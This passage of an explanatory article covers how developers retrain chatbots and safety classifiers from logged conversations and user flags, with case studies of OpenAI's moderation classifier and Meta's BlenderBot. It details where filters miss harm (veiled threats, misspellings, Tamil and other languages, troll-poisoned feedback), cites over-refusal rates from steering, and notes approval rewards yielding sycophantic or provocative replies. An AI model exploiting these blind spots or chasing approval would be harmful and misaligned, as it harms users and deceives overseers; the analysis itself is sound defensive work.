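# Retraining generative models on logged prompts and user feedback, and why harmful outputs still get through

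## How logged conversations become training data

Developers can correct a generative model (a program that writes text or draws images on request) after its release by retraining it on logged conversations. They store what users asked and what the model produced, search those records for outputs that break their rules, and train the model, or a filter around it, so that the same requests no longer produce such outputs. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that human reviewers assess whether replies were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful and suggest improved ones, which help later models respond better.

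An inappropriate output is text or an image that violates the developer's own policy, so the same output can be inappropriate at one company and acceptable at another.

Developers also test models before release, but these tests cover far fewer requests than real use does. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers safely throughout a small beta test but reveals dangerous information once it is processing billions of requests. Some failures show up only in this production traffic, which consists of users' requests and the model's replies after release.

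### One bad reply, from log to retraining

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot for a text message that will frighten a former partner into picking up the phone. The chatbot writes it, even though the developer's policy forbids help with harassment.

The developer's servers store each request and its reply together as a logged prompt. The developer can usually train on the pair unless the user has opted out or the account belongs to a business. Google, for example, deletes saved chats after 18 months by default but keeps the ones its reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

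Next, the developer has to pick this one reply out of millions. One tool for that is a safety classifier, a separate model that scores prompts or outputs for harm. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a current one that the company Reflection built for reviewing logs. It reads a request, with or without the reply, and returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm. The developer picks a threshold, and anything that scores above it goes to a reviewer. The developer can also use the scores to choose which unlabelled examples people should label next, a method called active learning. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports using this method on OpenAI's traffic.

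The other way to notice a bad reply is through user feedback, such as thumbs up or down, reports and complaints. This is close to useless for the frightening message, because the user got what they asked for. If they complain at all, it may be that the message was too mild. The person it harms never sees the chatbot, so they can't give feedback. Developers can also look for reactions in the user's next message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines such reactions in two collections of real chats and reports that simply promoting replies that drew a positive reaction, and suppressing those that drew a negative one, can make a model worse.

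If the classifier flags the message, a reviewer reads the exchange and decides whether it counts as harassment under the written policy. Reviewers often disagree. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians judging ChatGPT's replies in conversations about mental health agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. Harassment may be easier to judge. Developers also use other language models to label conversations, which is cheaper. Ovalle and colleagues had a panel of models label about 60,000 training records. On a sample of these, the panel matched the majority of three human annotators for 88% of requests and 83% of replies.

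If the label is right, the reviewer or a specialist writes what the chatbot should have said. Here that might be a refusal to help scare anyone and an offer to talk through what the user wants from the call. The request and the better reply form a training example.

The developer should also keep some versions of the request out of training and try them on every later model. If the same wording is in both the training set and the test, the model may score well only because it memorised the answer. OpenAI takes this approach with whole subjects. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance on the chatbot and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models.

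### What the training changes

Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In the simplest version, the developer shows the generator (the model that writes the text, not the filters around it) the original request and adjusts its weights to make the better reply more probable. One example changes a large model very little, so developers collect or generate many similar ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this in rounds. Each round involved training a language model, generating prompts meant to make it either give harmful help or refuse harmless requests, and adding the prompts that worked to the data for the next round. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the final dataset for that stage of training. Beam's failures came from red-teaming, which is deliberately trying to make a model fail, but failures from logs can be added to the data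 in the same way.

Training against a bad reply does the opposite, making the rejected text less probable. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) did this with Meta's BlenderBot chatbot in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. This training alone does not determine what the generator will write instead, which is a reason to supply a good reply as well.

A reward model is a separate model that predicts how people would rate a reply. People compare two replies to the same request, and the model is trained to score the preferred one higher. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))). If A scores 2 points higher than B, that chance is about 88%. The generator then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and each update makes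 high-scoring replies more likely, a process called reinforcement learning.

A reward model is useful because it can score replies to requests that no reviewer has seen. A judgement about one frightening message can therefore affect how the generator handles others, and so can the reward model's mistakes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) explains that developers add a constraint to keep the generator close to its starting version because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from.

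### Retraining the generator or the classifier

The developer can now either retrain the generator to stop writing such messages or retrain the safety classifier to block them before they reach the user.

Retraining a generator is slow. Lambert (2025) estimates in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training a leading language model takes tens to hundreds of people and millions of dollars in data and computing. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI made five major updates to GPT‑4o, then the main ChatGPT model, in about a year. Each update involved new training, after which a candidate model had to pass automated tests, expert trials and safety checks before a small trial with real users.

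Retraining a classifier is a much smaller job than retraining a generative model. Iris Content Guard runs on a single data-centre processor. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, retrained a detector every week to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give help it was trained to refuse. They argued for keeping the detector separate because it can be updated quickly, while the safety training inside a released model often lags the newest jailbreaks by months or more.

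Adjusting the system prompt, the standing instructions that a released model receives with every conversation, is an even quicker fix. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says that the company can do this or update the reward models used in training when its checks flag harmful outputs.

A developer will usually want to retrain both the classifier and the generator, since the classifier can cover the months before the next generator arrives. But the classifier can only block the frightening message. The generator is still just as likely to write it, and whatever gets past the filter reaches the user. If the same classifier is also used to search the logs, a harmful reply that it scores as safe will reach the user and also be left out of the training data.

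### Counting the misses

Suppose a chatbot gives a million replies, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier checks them all. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful replies | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Harmless replies | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All replies | 10,049 | 989,951 | 1,000,000 |

Prevalence is how often a kind of output occurs in all traffic, here 100 in a million, or 1 in 10,000. The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that the detector passes as harmless, here 50 out of 100, or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags as harmful, here 9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%.

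Even with a false positive rate of 1%, reviewers would read about 200 flagged replies for each harmful one they found. OpenAI compares this to screening for a rare disease, where a very accurate test can still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful content but also gives reviewers more false alarms to check. When Ovalle and colleagues let Iris Content Guard flag at most 5% of safe items in their own benchmark, it caught 93.2% of harmful replies and 78.6% of harmful requests. At those rates, it would catch about 93 of the 100 harmful replies in the million above, along with about 50,000 false alarms. Results on real traffic could be better or worse, and Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to set thresholds using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

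### Five ways out, and a formula for three of them

A harmful output can escape the loop at five points:

1. The developer does not log it, or may not use the log.
2. No classifier, user or reviewer notices it.
3. Someone notices it, but the label is wrong.
4. The developer trains on it, but the fix does not carry over to variants of the request.
5. The fix works for a while and then goes out of date, because what users send has changed. This change is called distribution shift.

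Simple arithmetic covers the first three. Say that a kind of harmful request turns up with frequency *p*, and that the generator always complies. Each case gets noticed with probability *d* and then correctly labelled with probability *q*. A random conversation therefore yields a usable example with probability *pdq*. The chance that *N* usable conversations yield none at all is (1 − *pdq*)^*N*, which for small *pdq* is very nearly exp(−*Npdq*). So the chance of catching this kind of request at least once is about

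1 − exp(−*Npdq*)

provided the conversations are independent of one another.

With a million usable conversations, *d* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.9, a developer can expect 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 45 correctly labelled examples if the request occurs once in 10,000 conversations, and is practically certain to get at least one. If the request occurs once in 10 million, the expected number is 0.045 and the chance of getting any is about 4%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 67 million usable conversations.

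More data makes up for a low *p* but not for *d* = 0, because the product is then zero whatever *N* is. The frightening message could easily be such a case, because the user is satisfied and a classifier may not flag the message if its wording is understated enough ("I know what time you finish work").

The formula makes the loop look more effective than it is, partly because a single *d* hides variation between kinds of harmful content. Suppose a classifier always catches openly violent threats and never catches veiled ones, and the two are equally common. Its average *d* is 0.5, so the formula predicts plenty of examples, but all of them will be open threats. Published averages hide similar gaps. At the threshold where Iris Content Guard caught 78.6% of harmful requests overall, it caught 61.1% of those about chemical weapons.

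*p* is not a fixed number either, since generators do not answer the same request the same way each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions, with no jailbreaks, to Llama‑3.1‑8B, a small open model from Meta. When they took one answer per question, choosing the most likely word at each step, 1.6% of the questions got harmful help. When they drew 10,000 answers per question at random, 74% got it at least once. Rewording a question, without any attempt to trick the model, could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. So if a developer tries a logged prompt once and gets a refusal, that is only weak evidence that the model will refuse it again.

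### After the catch

Retraining on a caught example helps only if the chatbot also learns to handle variants of it. It should refuse to write the frightening message even when the user asks in Spanish or misspells half the words. But it should still help someone write to a former partner to get their keys back, or scare their friends into coming to a Halloween party. Refusing harmless requests like these because they resemble a harmful one is called over-refusal.

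*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tests this using 400 cases in which open models had given harmful help. For each case, the researchers generated 19 harmful variants (paraphrases, translations, misspellings) and 10 harmless requests that shared either its structure or its alarming words. They tried to repair the models with forms of activation steering, which pushes a model's internal signals towards refusal while it runs, without changing its weights.

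On Google's small Gemma 4B model, the least selective method raised refusals of harmful prompts from 18.2% to 87.1%, but it also raised refusals of similar, harmless prompts from 1.2% to 71.6%. A more selective method did much better on Qwen 3B, another small model, which refused 92.5% of the harmful prompts and 5.8% of the harmless ones. Broad tests can miss unnecessary refusals. One method lowered Llama 8B's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, by only 0.07 points but raised its refusals of the harmless prompts by 26.3 points.

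These figures come from steering a model rather than retraining it, so a developer cannot use them to estimate how much a fine-tuned model would over-refuse. The same test would work just as well on a retrained model, but a developer who checks only the original prompt would not find out whether the model over-refuses.

Even a fix that generalizes becomes less effective over time. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of jailbreak prompts and found that, without retraining, it missed more jailbreaks as the months passed. A test set drawn from that first month would not have shown the decline, because the detector had been trained on prompts from the same period.

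## OpenAI's moderation classifier, 2022

A few months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI published a detailed account, by Markov and colleagues, of how it had trained a safety classifier on its own production traffic. The classifier gives each text eight scores. Five cover sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three cover especially severe kinds: sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and graphic violence.

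Public collections of abusive text were not enough to train the classifier. They mostly held short passages from places like Wikipedia and Twitter, and classifiers trained only on them did badly on the much longer texts that OpenAI's customers sent.

In September 2024 OpenAI replaced the 2022 model with one built on GPT‑4o, which scores images as well as text and covers 13 categories. OpenAI's guide for developers still uses the replacement, in examples that pair it with GPT‑6.2 Astra, the company's current flagship. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the same loop of real traffic, active learning, expert labels and synthetic examples as the 2022 paper, and refers readers to that paper for the details.

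### Choosing what people label

The main difficulty was that the worst content is rare. In a sample of user prompts, OpenAI found self-harm in 0.04% and threatening hate in 0.017%. Someone who read 10,000 random prompts would expect to find four with self-harm and one or two with threatening hate.

OpenAI therefore began each round by drawing a large random sample of traffic, masking personal details and scoring the sample with the latest version of the classifier. It then used three methods in parallel to pick texts for people to label.

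One route picked texts at random, so that part of the training data still looked like ordinary traffic. Another picked from texts that scored above a threshold in some category, since these were likely to be harmful. The last picked texts with a score close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain, because either label on such a text teaches the classifier more than confirmation that a text scoring 0.99 is harmful.

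OpenAI then pooled the texts from all three routes and reweighted them using metadata, so that large groups would not crowd out small ones. It gave each group a weight proportional to the square root of its size. Markov and colleagues do not say what the metadata was. If it was the app that sent the text, and one app supplied 10,000 texts and another 100, the larger app would get 10 times as many places in the sample as the smaller one, instead of the 100 times it would get if sampling were proportional to size.

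The balance between the routes was not fixed. OpenAI changed it as traffic changed and as different categories came to need the most work.

### Labels and audits

External annotators labelled the data. OpenAI held regular sessions to review borderline cases and disagreements between the annotators and its own auditors, then rewrote the instructions to settle them.

Rarity also makes labels hard to check, because an annotator who marked every text as free of threatening hate would be right more than 99.9% of the time on random traffic. The auditors therefore reviewed 20 texts per category instead of measuring overall agreement. Annotators had labelled 10 of them as harmful, and checking these could reveal texts wrongly labelled as harmful. The classifier had scored the other 10 above 50%, and checking those could reveal harmful texts that annotators had missed.

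The auditors summarised the result as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that are flagged). Suppose annotators called 14 of the 20 texts harmful, and the auditors agreed about 12 of these but found 3 more that the annotators had missed. Precision is 12/14, recall is 12/15, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.83. Twenty texts are too few to estimate an error rate precisely, but they can be enough to show that annotators have misunderstood a category and need retraining.

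OpenAI also used classifiers to look for wrong labels. It split the training data in two, trained a classifier on each half and had each one score the other half. OpenAI flagged the texts where a classifier disagreed with the existing label, then audited a random sample of them. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, people relabelled every flagged text.

### Synthetic examples

For some categories, OpenAI had almost no data to start from. It used GPT‑3, its main language model at the time, to write the first examples of self-harm text. To vary the results, OpenAI filled in a template with random choices for details such as the narrator, the type of text and the writing level. When a category was still short of examples after several rounds of active learning, OpenAI gave the model real harmful texts and had it write more like them. People labelled the results, which noticeably improved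 the classifier.

Adding synthetic texts without human labels made the classifier worse. OpenAI had generated twice as many of these texts as it had labelled examples, and assumed that each one was harmful or safe according to the prompt that produced it.

### What active learning found

To see how much active learning helped, OpenAI ran the process once with it and once with purely random selection. Both runs started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, OpenAI trained a classifier, used it to score 500,000 samples of production traffic, had people label about 2,000 of those samples, and added them to the training set.

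About 40% of the samples that active learning selected were harmful in at least one category, compared with 3.4% of the random samples. By category, the increase ranged from 10-fold for sexual content involving minors to 22-fold for threatening hate.

Threatening hate made up 0.03% of the random samples, so a pool of 500,000 would contain about 150 cases. Labelling 2,000 samples chosen at random would find 0.6 cases on average. Labelling 2,000 chosen by active learning, where the rate was 0.67%, would find about 13. The other 137 or so cases would stay unlabelled, which would matter little if the 13 are typical of them.

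The 0.03% is a rough estimate. It corresponds to about two cases among 6,000 random labels (three rounds of 2,000), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004% to 0.12%, which would put between 20 and 600 cases in the pool. The 22-fold gain is just as uncertain because it compares about 40 cases with about 2. The 17-fold gain for sexual content is much more certain because random selection found about 90 cases.

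To check whether finding more harmful text improved the classifier, OpenAI measured AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. AUPRC averages precision over every level of recall, so it does not depend on any one threshold. Suppose two of ten messages are harmful and the classifier ranks them first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 at the first harmful message and 2/4 at the second harmful one, which gives an AUPRC of about 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random ranking scores roughly the prevalence of harmful messages, which for self-harm in this traffic would be about 0.001.

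In a separate experiment, OpenAI trained one classifier on about 90,000 public examples and 69,000 synthetic ones, then trained another on the same data plus 60,000 labelled production samples. The table shows the results alongside the selection rates from the first experiment.

| Category | Share of random samples | Share of samples from active learning | AUPRC without production samples | AUPRC with them |
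|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 0.093 | 0.443 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 0.086 | 0.621 |

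The score for self-harm rose the most, from 0.086 to 0.621. Adding just any data would probably not have produced that gain. When OpenAI added the 69,000 synthetic examples to the public data, the self-harm score rose only from 0.063 to 0.086, and the graphic violence score fell from 0.165 to 0.093. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because OpenAI wrote those examples mainly to correct a problem with the hate category.

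Production traffic was useful even before anyone labelled it. OpenAI tried domain adversarial training, which adjusts the classifier until its internal representations of public and production text are hard to tell apart, so that what it learns from one carries over to the other. When only public data was labelled, this raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. When the training data included labelled production samples, it added only 0.011 to the self-harm score and slightly lowered the score for hate.

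All these scores come from a test set of about 5,500 production samples. Markov and colleagues do not say whether OpenAI drew them at random or used active learning to find more harmful ones. A random sample would include around five cases of self-harm and one or two of threatening hate, so the AUPRC for those categories would be very noisy. If OpenAI used active learning, the test set would tend to leave out the same harmful texts as the training data.

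### Harm that the classifier scores as safe

Active learning can miss harmful text that the classifier scores low, because those scores largely determine what people label. If a veiled threat scores 0.02, that is too low for the high-score route and too far from 0.5 to be selected as uncertain, so the threat can reach a labeller only through the random route.

Random sampling is unlikely to show a labeller such a threat. OpenAI did not publish the size of the random share, so suppose it is a third of the 2,000 labels, or about 670. If threats like this occur once in 100,000 samples, the pool contains about five, and the chance that a labeller sees one is below 1% per round. OpenAI would need about 150 rounds to expect a single example. Scoring more traffic would not help, because the number of random labels would stay the same.

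Because no one corrects the low score, the next version of the classifier trains without any such threats. It will probably score them low again, which would keep them out of the following round of training too.

This kind of active learning is much better at correcting a classifier that flags too much than one that confidently passes harmful text. If the classifier gives a harmless text a score of 0.95, the high-score route can send it to a person, who labels it as safe.

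OpenAI's quality checks have the same weakness. Its auditors look for missed harm among texts that the classifier scored above 50%, and the two classifiers that check each other's labels both learn from data that went through the same selection. Red-teaming does not depend on the scores. OpenAI's staff did it before each release, but Markov and colleagues say their method could not scale. User complaints can also reveal failures that the classifier scores as safe.

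Another option is diversity sampling, which groups similar texts and labels some from every group. A group of veiled threats could then get a few labels even if every threat in it scored 0.02. OpenAI had not tried this because of the computation it required.

To measure how much harmful content gets low scores from a classifier, people have to label a very large sample selected without one. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from one day in September 2022. About 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, and the best classifier for each language put roughly half of these in the top 3.2% of scores.

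At those rates, a pool of 500,000 tweets would contain about 1,450 hateful ones. Half would be among the 16,000 highest-scoring tweets, and the rest would be scattered through the remaining 484,000, at about one in 670. The random route in the example above would therefore yield about one per round.

Tonneau and colleagues consider the ranking useful for moderation, because reviewers who start at the top can remove a lot of hate at a manageable cost. It is probably not good enough for training, because some low-scoring hate is likely to differ in kind from high-scoring hate. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's, with more than five million queries. It found that all five let through too much implicit hate, which relies on coded messages and does not name the group it targets.

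OpenAI's newer tools reduce this blind spot but don't remove it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal model called Safety Reasoner, which reads the written policy and reasons about whether a text violates it, so OpenAI can change the policy without retraining a classifier. Running the model on everything would take too much time and computing power, so in areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers like the ones in the moderation service choose what it reviews. OpenAI tunes these classifiers for high recall, but any harmful texts they miss never reach Safety Reasoner.

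Labelled examples are still useful. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, the public version of this approach.

### Identity words and misspellings

The classifier also learned false associations from some of its training examples. Earlier versions gave the text "black women." a high hate score. They could do the same with "all immigrants.", probably because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained this phrase were hateful. The # sign also raised the hate score, likely because many of the hateful examples came from collections of tweets.

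OpenAI wrote the 69,000 synthetic examples to teach the classifier that neither an insult nor the word "black" is enough by itself to make a sentence hateful. It filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group of people or an object, like a black blanket. OpenAI labeled the sentences about people as hateful and the ones about objects as safe. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

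This reduced the problem but did not solve it. Markov and colleagues warn that the word "gay" may still raise the score for hate, and "her" may raise the score for sexual content. OpenAI gives a similar warning about the current model, and *Lost in Moderation* found that commercial services often rely on words like "black" to predict hate. A filter may therefore block ordinary conversation about the groups that hate speech targets.

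Misspellings cause the opposite error. OpenAI noticed this while checking which words the classifier's scores depended on. It deleted pieces of each training example as long as the score stayed above 0.8, which cut the average text from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe according to other companies' filters and keyword lists. The rest included stray punctuation and bits of deliberately altered words, and Markov and colleagues concluded that the classifier was weak on typos and disguised spelling. They planned to add more altered text to the training data.

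### Languages other than English

Only about 5% of the training samples were in a language other than English. Most of OpenAI's traffic was in English, and the company had not yet rigorously tested the classifier on other languages. Active learning can prolong such a gap because harmful text that the classifier scores as safe rarely gets labeled.

OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports that the new model scored 42% higher than its predecessor on an internal test of 40 languages, and that its results in languages such as Spanish, Polish and Vietnamese beat the old model's results in English. The largest gain was in Telugu, where the new model scored 6.4 times as high. The old model was poor in Telugu, since AUPRC cannot exceed 1 and its score must therefore have been below 0.16.

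Performance in English had much less room to improve, and hate detection may not have improved at all. On the public test set that OpenAI released in 2022, which is about 96% English, the original classifier scored 0.797 for hate and the 2024 model scored 0.790. The harassment score rose from 0.619 to 0.832. The test's labels follow the 2022 policy, so a model trained on later rules could lose points for following those rules.

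Independent tests since the upgrade have found that OpenAI's filter still performs far worse in some languages than in others. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran the same 1,341 messages through moderation filters in four languages of Singapore. OpenAI's filter had an F1 score of 66% in Singlish (the local variety of English), 68% in Chinese and 63% in Malay, but only 7% in Tamil. An F1 score that low means it caught about 4% of the harmful Tamil messages.

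About a fifth of the messages came from an automated search for mistakes made by five filters, including OpenAI's, so the test is harder than ordinary traffic. But that cannot explain the drop in Tamil, because the messages were the same in every language. Poor translation is also an unlikely explanation, since Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored 74% on the same Tamil text. The threshold may be part of the reason. Chua and colleagues used 0.5 for every language, and OpenAI's filter might have caught more harmful Tamil messages at a lower threshold.

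General-purpose language models also miss much harmful content when developers use them as filters. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that GPT‑5.1 found only 45% of the harmful prompts in RTP‑LX, a multilingual test, although 97% of what it flagged was harmful. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) found that filters scored highest in English and did not do as well in African languages. In the Twitter data, Tonneau and colleagues found that detection was especially poor in non-European languages.

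A larger model does not always catch more harmful text. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested open filters on hateful statements that contained no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. One was Qwen3Guard, which its developers say covers 119 languages. Its small version missed 15% of the statements in English and 72% in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. The large version missed fewer in English (9%) but more in Latin-alphabet Hindi (77%) and in Arabic (63%, compared with 50% for the small version).

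Two of the three authors work for a company that sells safety software, and Qwen3Guard's developers built it to judge requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. But the test used the same kind of statement in every language, and the native speakers who had labelled the Hindi and Arabic cases distinguished hateful statements from harmless ones far better than either version did.

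## BlenderBot 3x, a chatbot retrained on what users flagged

OpenAI's 2022 paper was about training a filter. Around the same time, Meta ran a public experiment in retraining the chatbot itself. In August 2022 it put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a website, invited people to mark its bad replies, and used the records to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Far more capable chatbots superseded both long ago, but the two are still worth studying because Meta released the conversations, user feedback and paid ratings, and published results for the methods that failed as well as those that worked.

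BlenderBot 3 was fine-tuned for conversation from OPT‑175B, a Meta language model with 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights). It could search the internet and remember earlier chats. A safety classifier checked its replies, and the system replaced any that looked unsafe with a stock one. An earlier Meta paper, *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), describes this kind of safety layer. If the classifier flags the user's message or the bot's reply as unsafe, the bot gives a noncommittal answer or suggests a new topic from a list of 1,087 safe ones.

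Within days of BlenderBot 3's launch, Hearing (2022) reported in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* that the bot had shown signs of anti-Semitism and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. In response, Meta research director Joelle Pineau wrote in an update to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) that users had flagged 0.11% of the bot's replies as inappropriate. In the original launch post, Meta had given a figure of 0.16% and wrote of narrowing the gap to an ideal of zero.

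### Who talked to the bot

Meta eventually released over 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback, all from adults in the United States who had agreed to share them. Xu and colleagues classed about 30% of these people as "adversarial", meaning that they tried to provoke the bot or sent it toxic messages.

The share of conversations counted as adversarial depends on the threshold. Meta counted a conversation as adversarial if the bot's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, which was true of 26% of the 227,637 conversations from the first 15 weeks. A threshold of 2% would raise the share to 42%, and a threshold of 1% would raise it to 47%.

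Crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) judged 23% of users' messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations, compared with 4.8% in ordinary ones. For the bot's messages, the rate was 2.4% in adversarial conversations and 0.59% in ordinary ones.

Publicity seems to have attracted some of the hostility. Before the launch, Meta recruited a small group of users through advertisements, and they were much less adversarial. After the press coverage, many conversations were about divisive politics, or about Meta and its chief executive. A chatbot trained only on the trial conversations would have been poorly prepared for the later ones.

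### What the flags caught

Users could click thumbs up or thumbs down on any reply and give a reason for a thumbs down. In those first 15 weeks, they marked 2,272 of the bot's messages as inappropriate. Meta had three crowdworkers judge each of these messages, and in 45.8% of cases at least two of them called the message good.

The flags were still informative. Crowdworkers rated 54.2% of flagged replies as bad, about three times the 17.5% rate for replies without any feedback.

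A bigger problem was how many inappropriate messages users did not flag. In a broader sample, crowdworkers judged 1.1% of the bot's messages inappropriate. If that rate held for all 2.76 million messages, about 30,000 were inappropriate. Crowdworkers agreed that about 1,230 of the flagged messages were bad. Even if all of these were inappropriate, rather than off topic or nonsensical, users flagged only about 4% of the estimated total. Xu and colleagues do not report this percentage, which is an estimate from their figures.

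The 1.1% estimate depends on how the researchers chose the messages that crowdworkers rated, which they do not explain. It would be too high if they had taken too many from adversarial conversations, but the sample seems to have had the right mix. Adversarial conversations contained 29% of the bot's messages, and weighting the two groups' rates accordingly gives 0.71 × 0.59% + 0.29 × 2.4% = 1.1%.

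However, the sample contained only about 13,000 messages, roughly half of them from the bot, so the 1.1% corresponds to about 70 inappropriate replies. Sampling error alone means the flags could have caught anywhere from 3% to 5% of inappropriate replies. The number of flags is also slightly uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives a flag rate of 0.1007%, which would mean about 2,780 flags instead of 2,272 and raise the estimate from 4% to 5%.

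User flags alone would therefore give a *d* of about 0.04 in the formula from the first section. Meta's public figure of 0.11% was about a tenth of the rate crowdworkers later found, so a developer that uses complaints to measure harmful output can badly underestimate it.

Users flagged a smaller share of the bot's inappropriate replies in adversarial conversations than in ordinary ones. Replies were inappropriate about four times as often in adversarial conversations, but users flagged almost the same share of all replies in both (0.104% and 0.099%). Allowing for flags that crowdworkers rejected, users caught at most about 9% of inappropriate replies in ordinary conversations and 2% in adversarial ones. Users who had set out to get an offensive reply had little reason to flag it.

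### Users who give false feedback

Some users may also mislabel replies on purpose to teach the bot bad behavior. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested ways to filter out such users.

The researchers took messages that crowdworkers had already labelled as safe or unsafe and assigned about ten to each imaginary user. Half of the users were honest, and the other half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. They trained a small classifier on 200 of these messages and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled ones.

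The classifier's error rate was 4% when every user was honest and 31% with the trolls. Using an answer key to remove the trolls' data lowered it to 8%, which was about the best any filter could do, since removing data also leaves the classifier with less training data.

In practice, a filter has no known correct labels to check users' labels against. The most successful filter divided the data into several parts. For each part, it trained a classifier on the other parts and used it to predict that part's labels. It removed everything from any user whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often, then removed any remaining labels that disagreed. OpenAI used a similar idea to search for wrong labels in its moderation data.

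This filter reduced the error rate to 12%. Removing suspicious labels without considering who gave them reduced it only to 19%. Removing only whole users reduced it to 23%, partly because even the trolls got some labels right. The best filter caught 83% of the trolls' bad examples, but 46% of the examples it removed were fine.

No filter helped against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who send only disguised abuse and always label it safe. Ordinary training had an error rate of 21% with these users, and the filter that had worked best on other users raised it to 28%. The filters use a classifier to detect labels that look wrong, but in this case the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of disguised abuse for the classifier to learn from.

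Filtering out unreliable users also helped little with the real BlenderBot feedback. Xu and colleagues trained a model on users' clicks to predict whether crowdworkers would call a message good. It was right 80.7% of the time without filtering and 82.0% with it.

One possible reason is that trolls were not the main source of bad flags. Crowdworkers rejected 50% of the "inappropriate" flags from adversarial conversations and 44% of those from ordinary ones. Many of the rejected flags were probably careless clicks or honest disagreements about what counts as inappropriate, and a filter designed to catch trolls will do little about either.

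### Paid ratings and silent reactions

About 95% of the bot's messages had no feedback. To label them, Meta trained a reward model on the users' clicks, about 23,000 paid ratings, and several public collections of safe and unsafe messages. This reward model learned to classify single replies as good or bad instead of comparing two.

The paid ratings were much more useful than the clicks. A reward model trained on 1,931 paid ratings was right 82.5% of the time, while one trained on about 80,000 clicks, more than 40 times as many examples, was right 80.7% of the time. Adding all the clicks to 19,312 paid ratings raised accuracy only from 88.8% to 88.9%.

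The comparison somewhat favours the paid ratings, because crowdworkers also supplied the correct answers for the test. If users and crowdworkers disagree about what makes a good reply, a model that learned from users will score lower because of that disagreement.

Researchers can also make up for the shortage of clicks by using what people write next. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on 3.1 million BlenderBot replies to predict how users would react. A smaller BlenderBot then generated 20 candidate replies at a time, and a classifier selected the one most likely to get the desired reaction.

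Some reactions were bad targets. Using the classifier to choose replies that users were likely to answer at all raised the share of controversial replies from 17% to 24.5% and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Pang and colleagues suggest that these replies may have provoked people into continuing the conversation. Choosing replies that were likely to get a joyful response of at least five words instead reduced the shares to 8.5% and 6%.

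A reply can also be both popular and unfriendly. Crowdworkers most liked the replies from the classifier that aimed for answers of 20 words or more, but 12.5% of those replies were unfriendly. Rewarding a chatbot for approval may therefore not make it behave better, as OpenAI found when it gave users' approval more weight in ChatGPT in 2025.

### The Cringe loss

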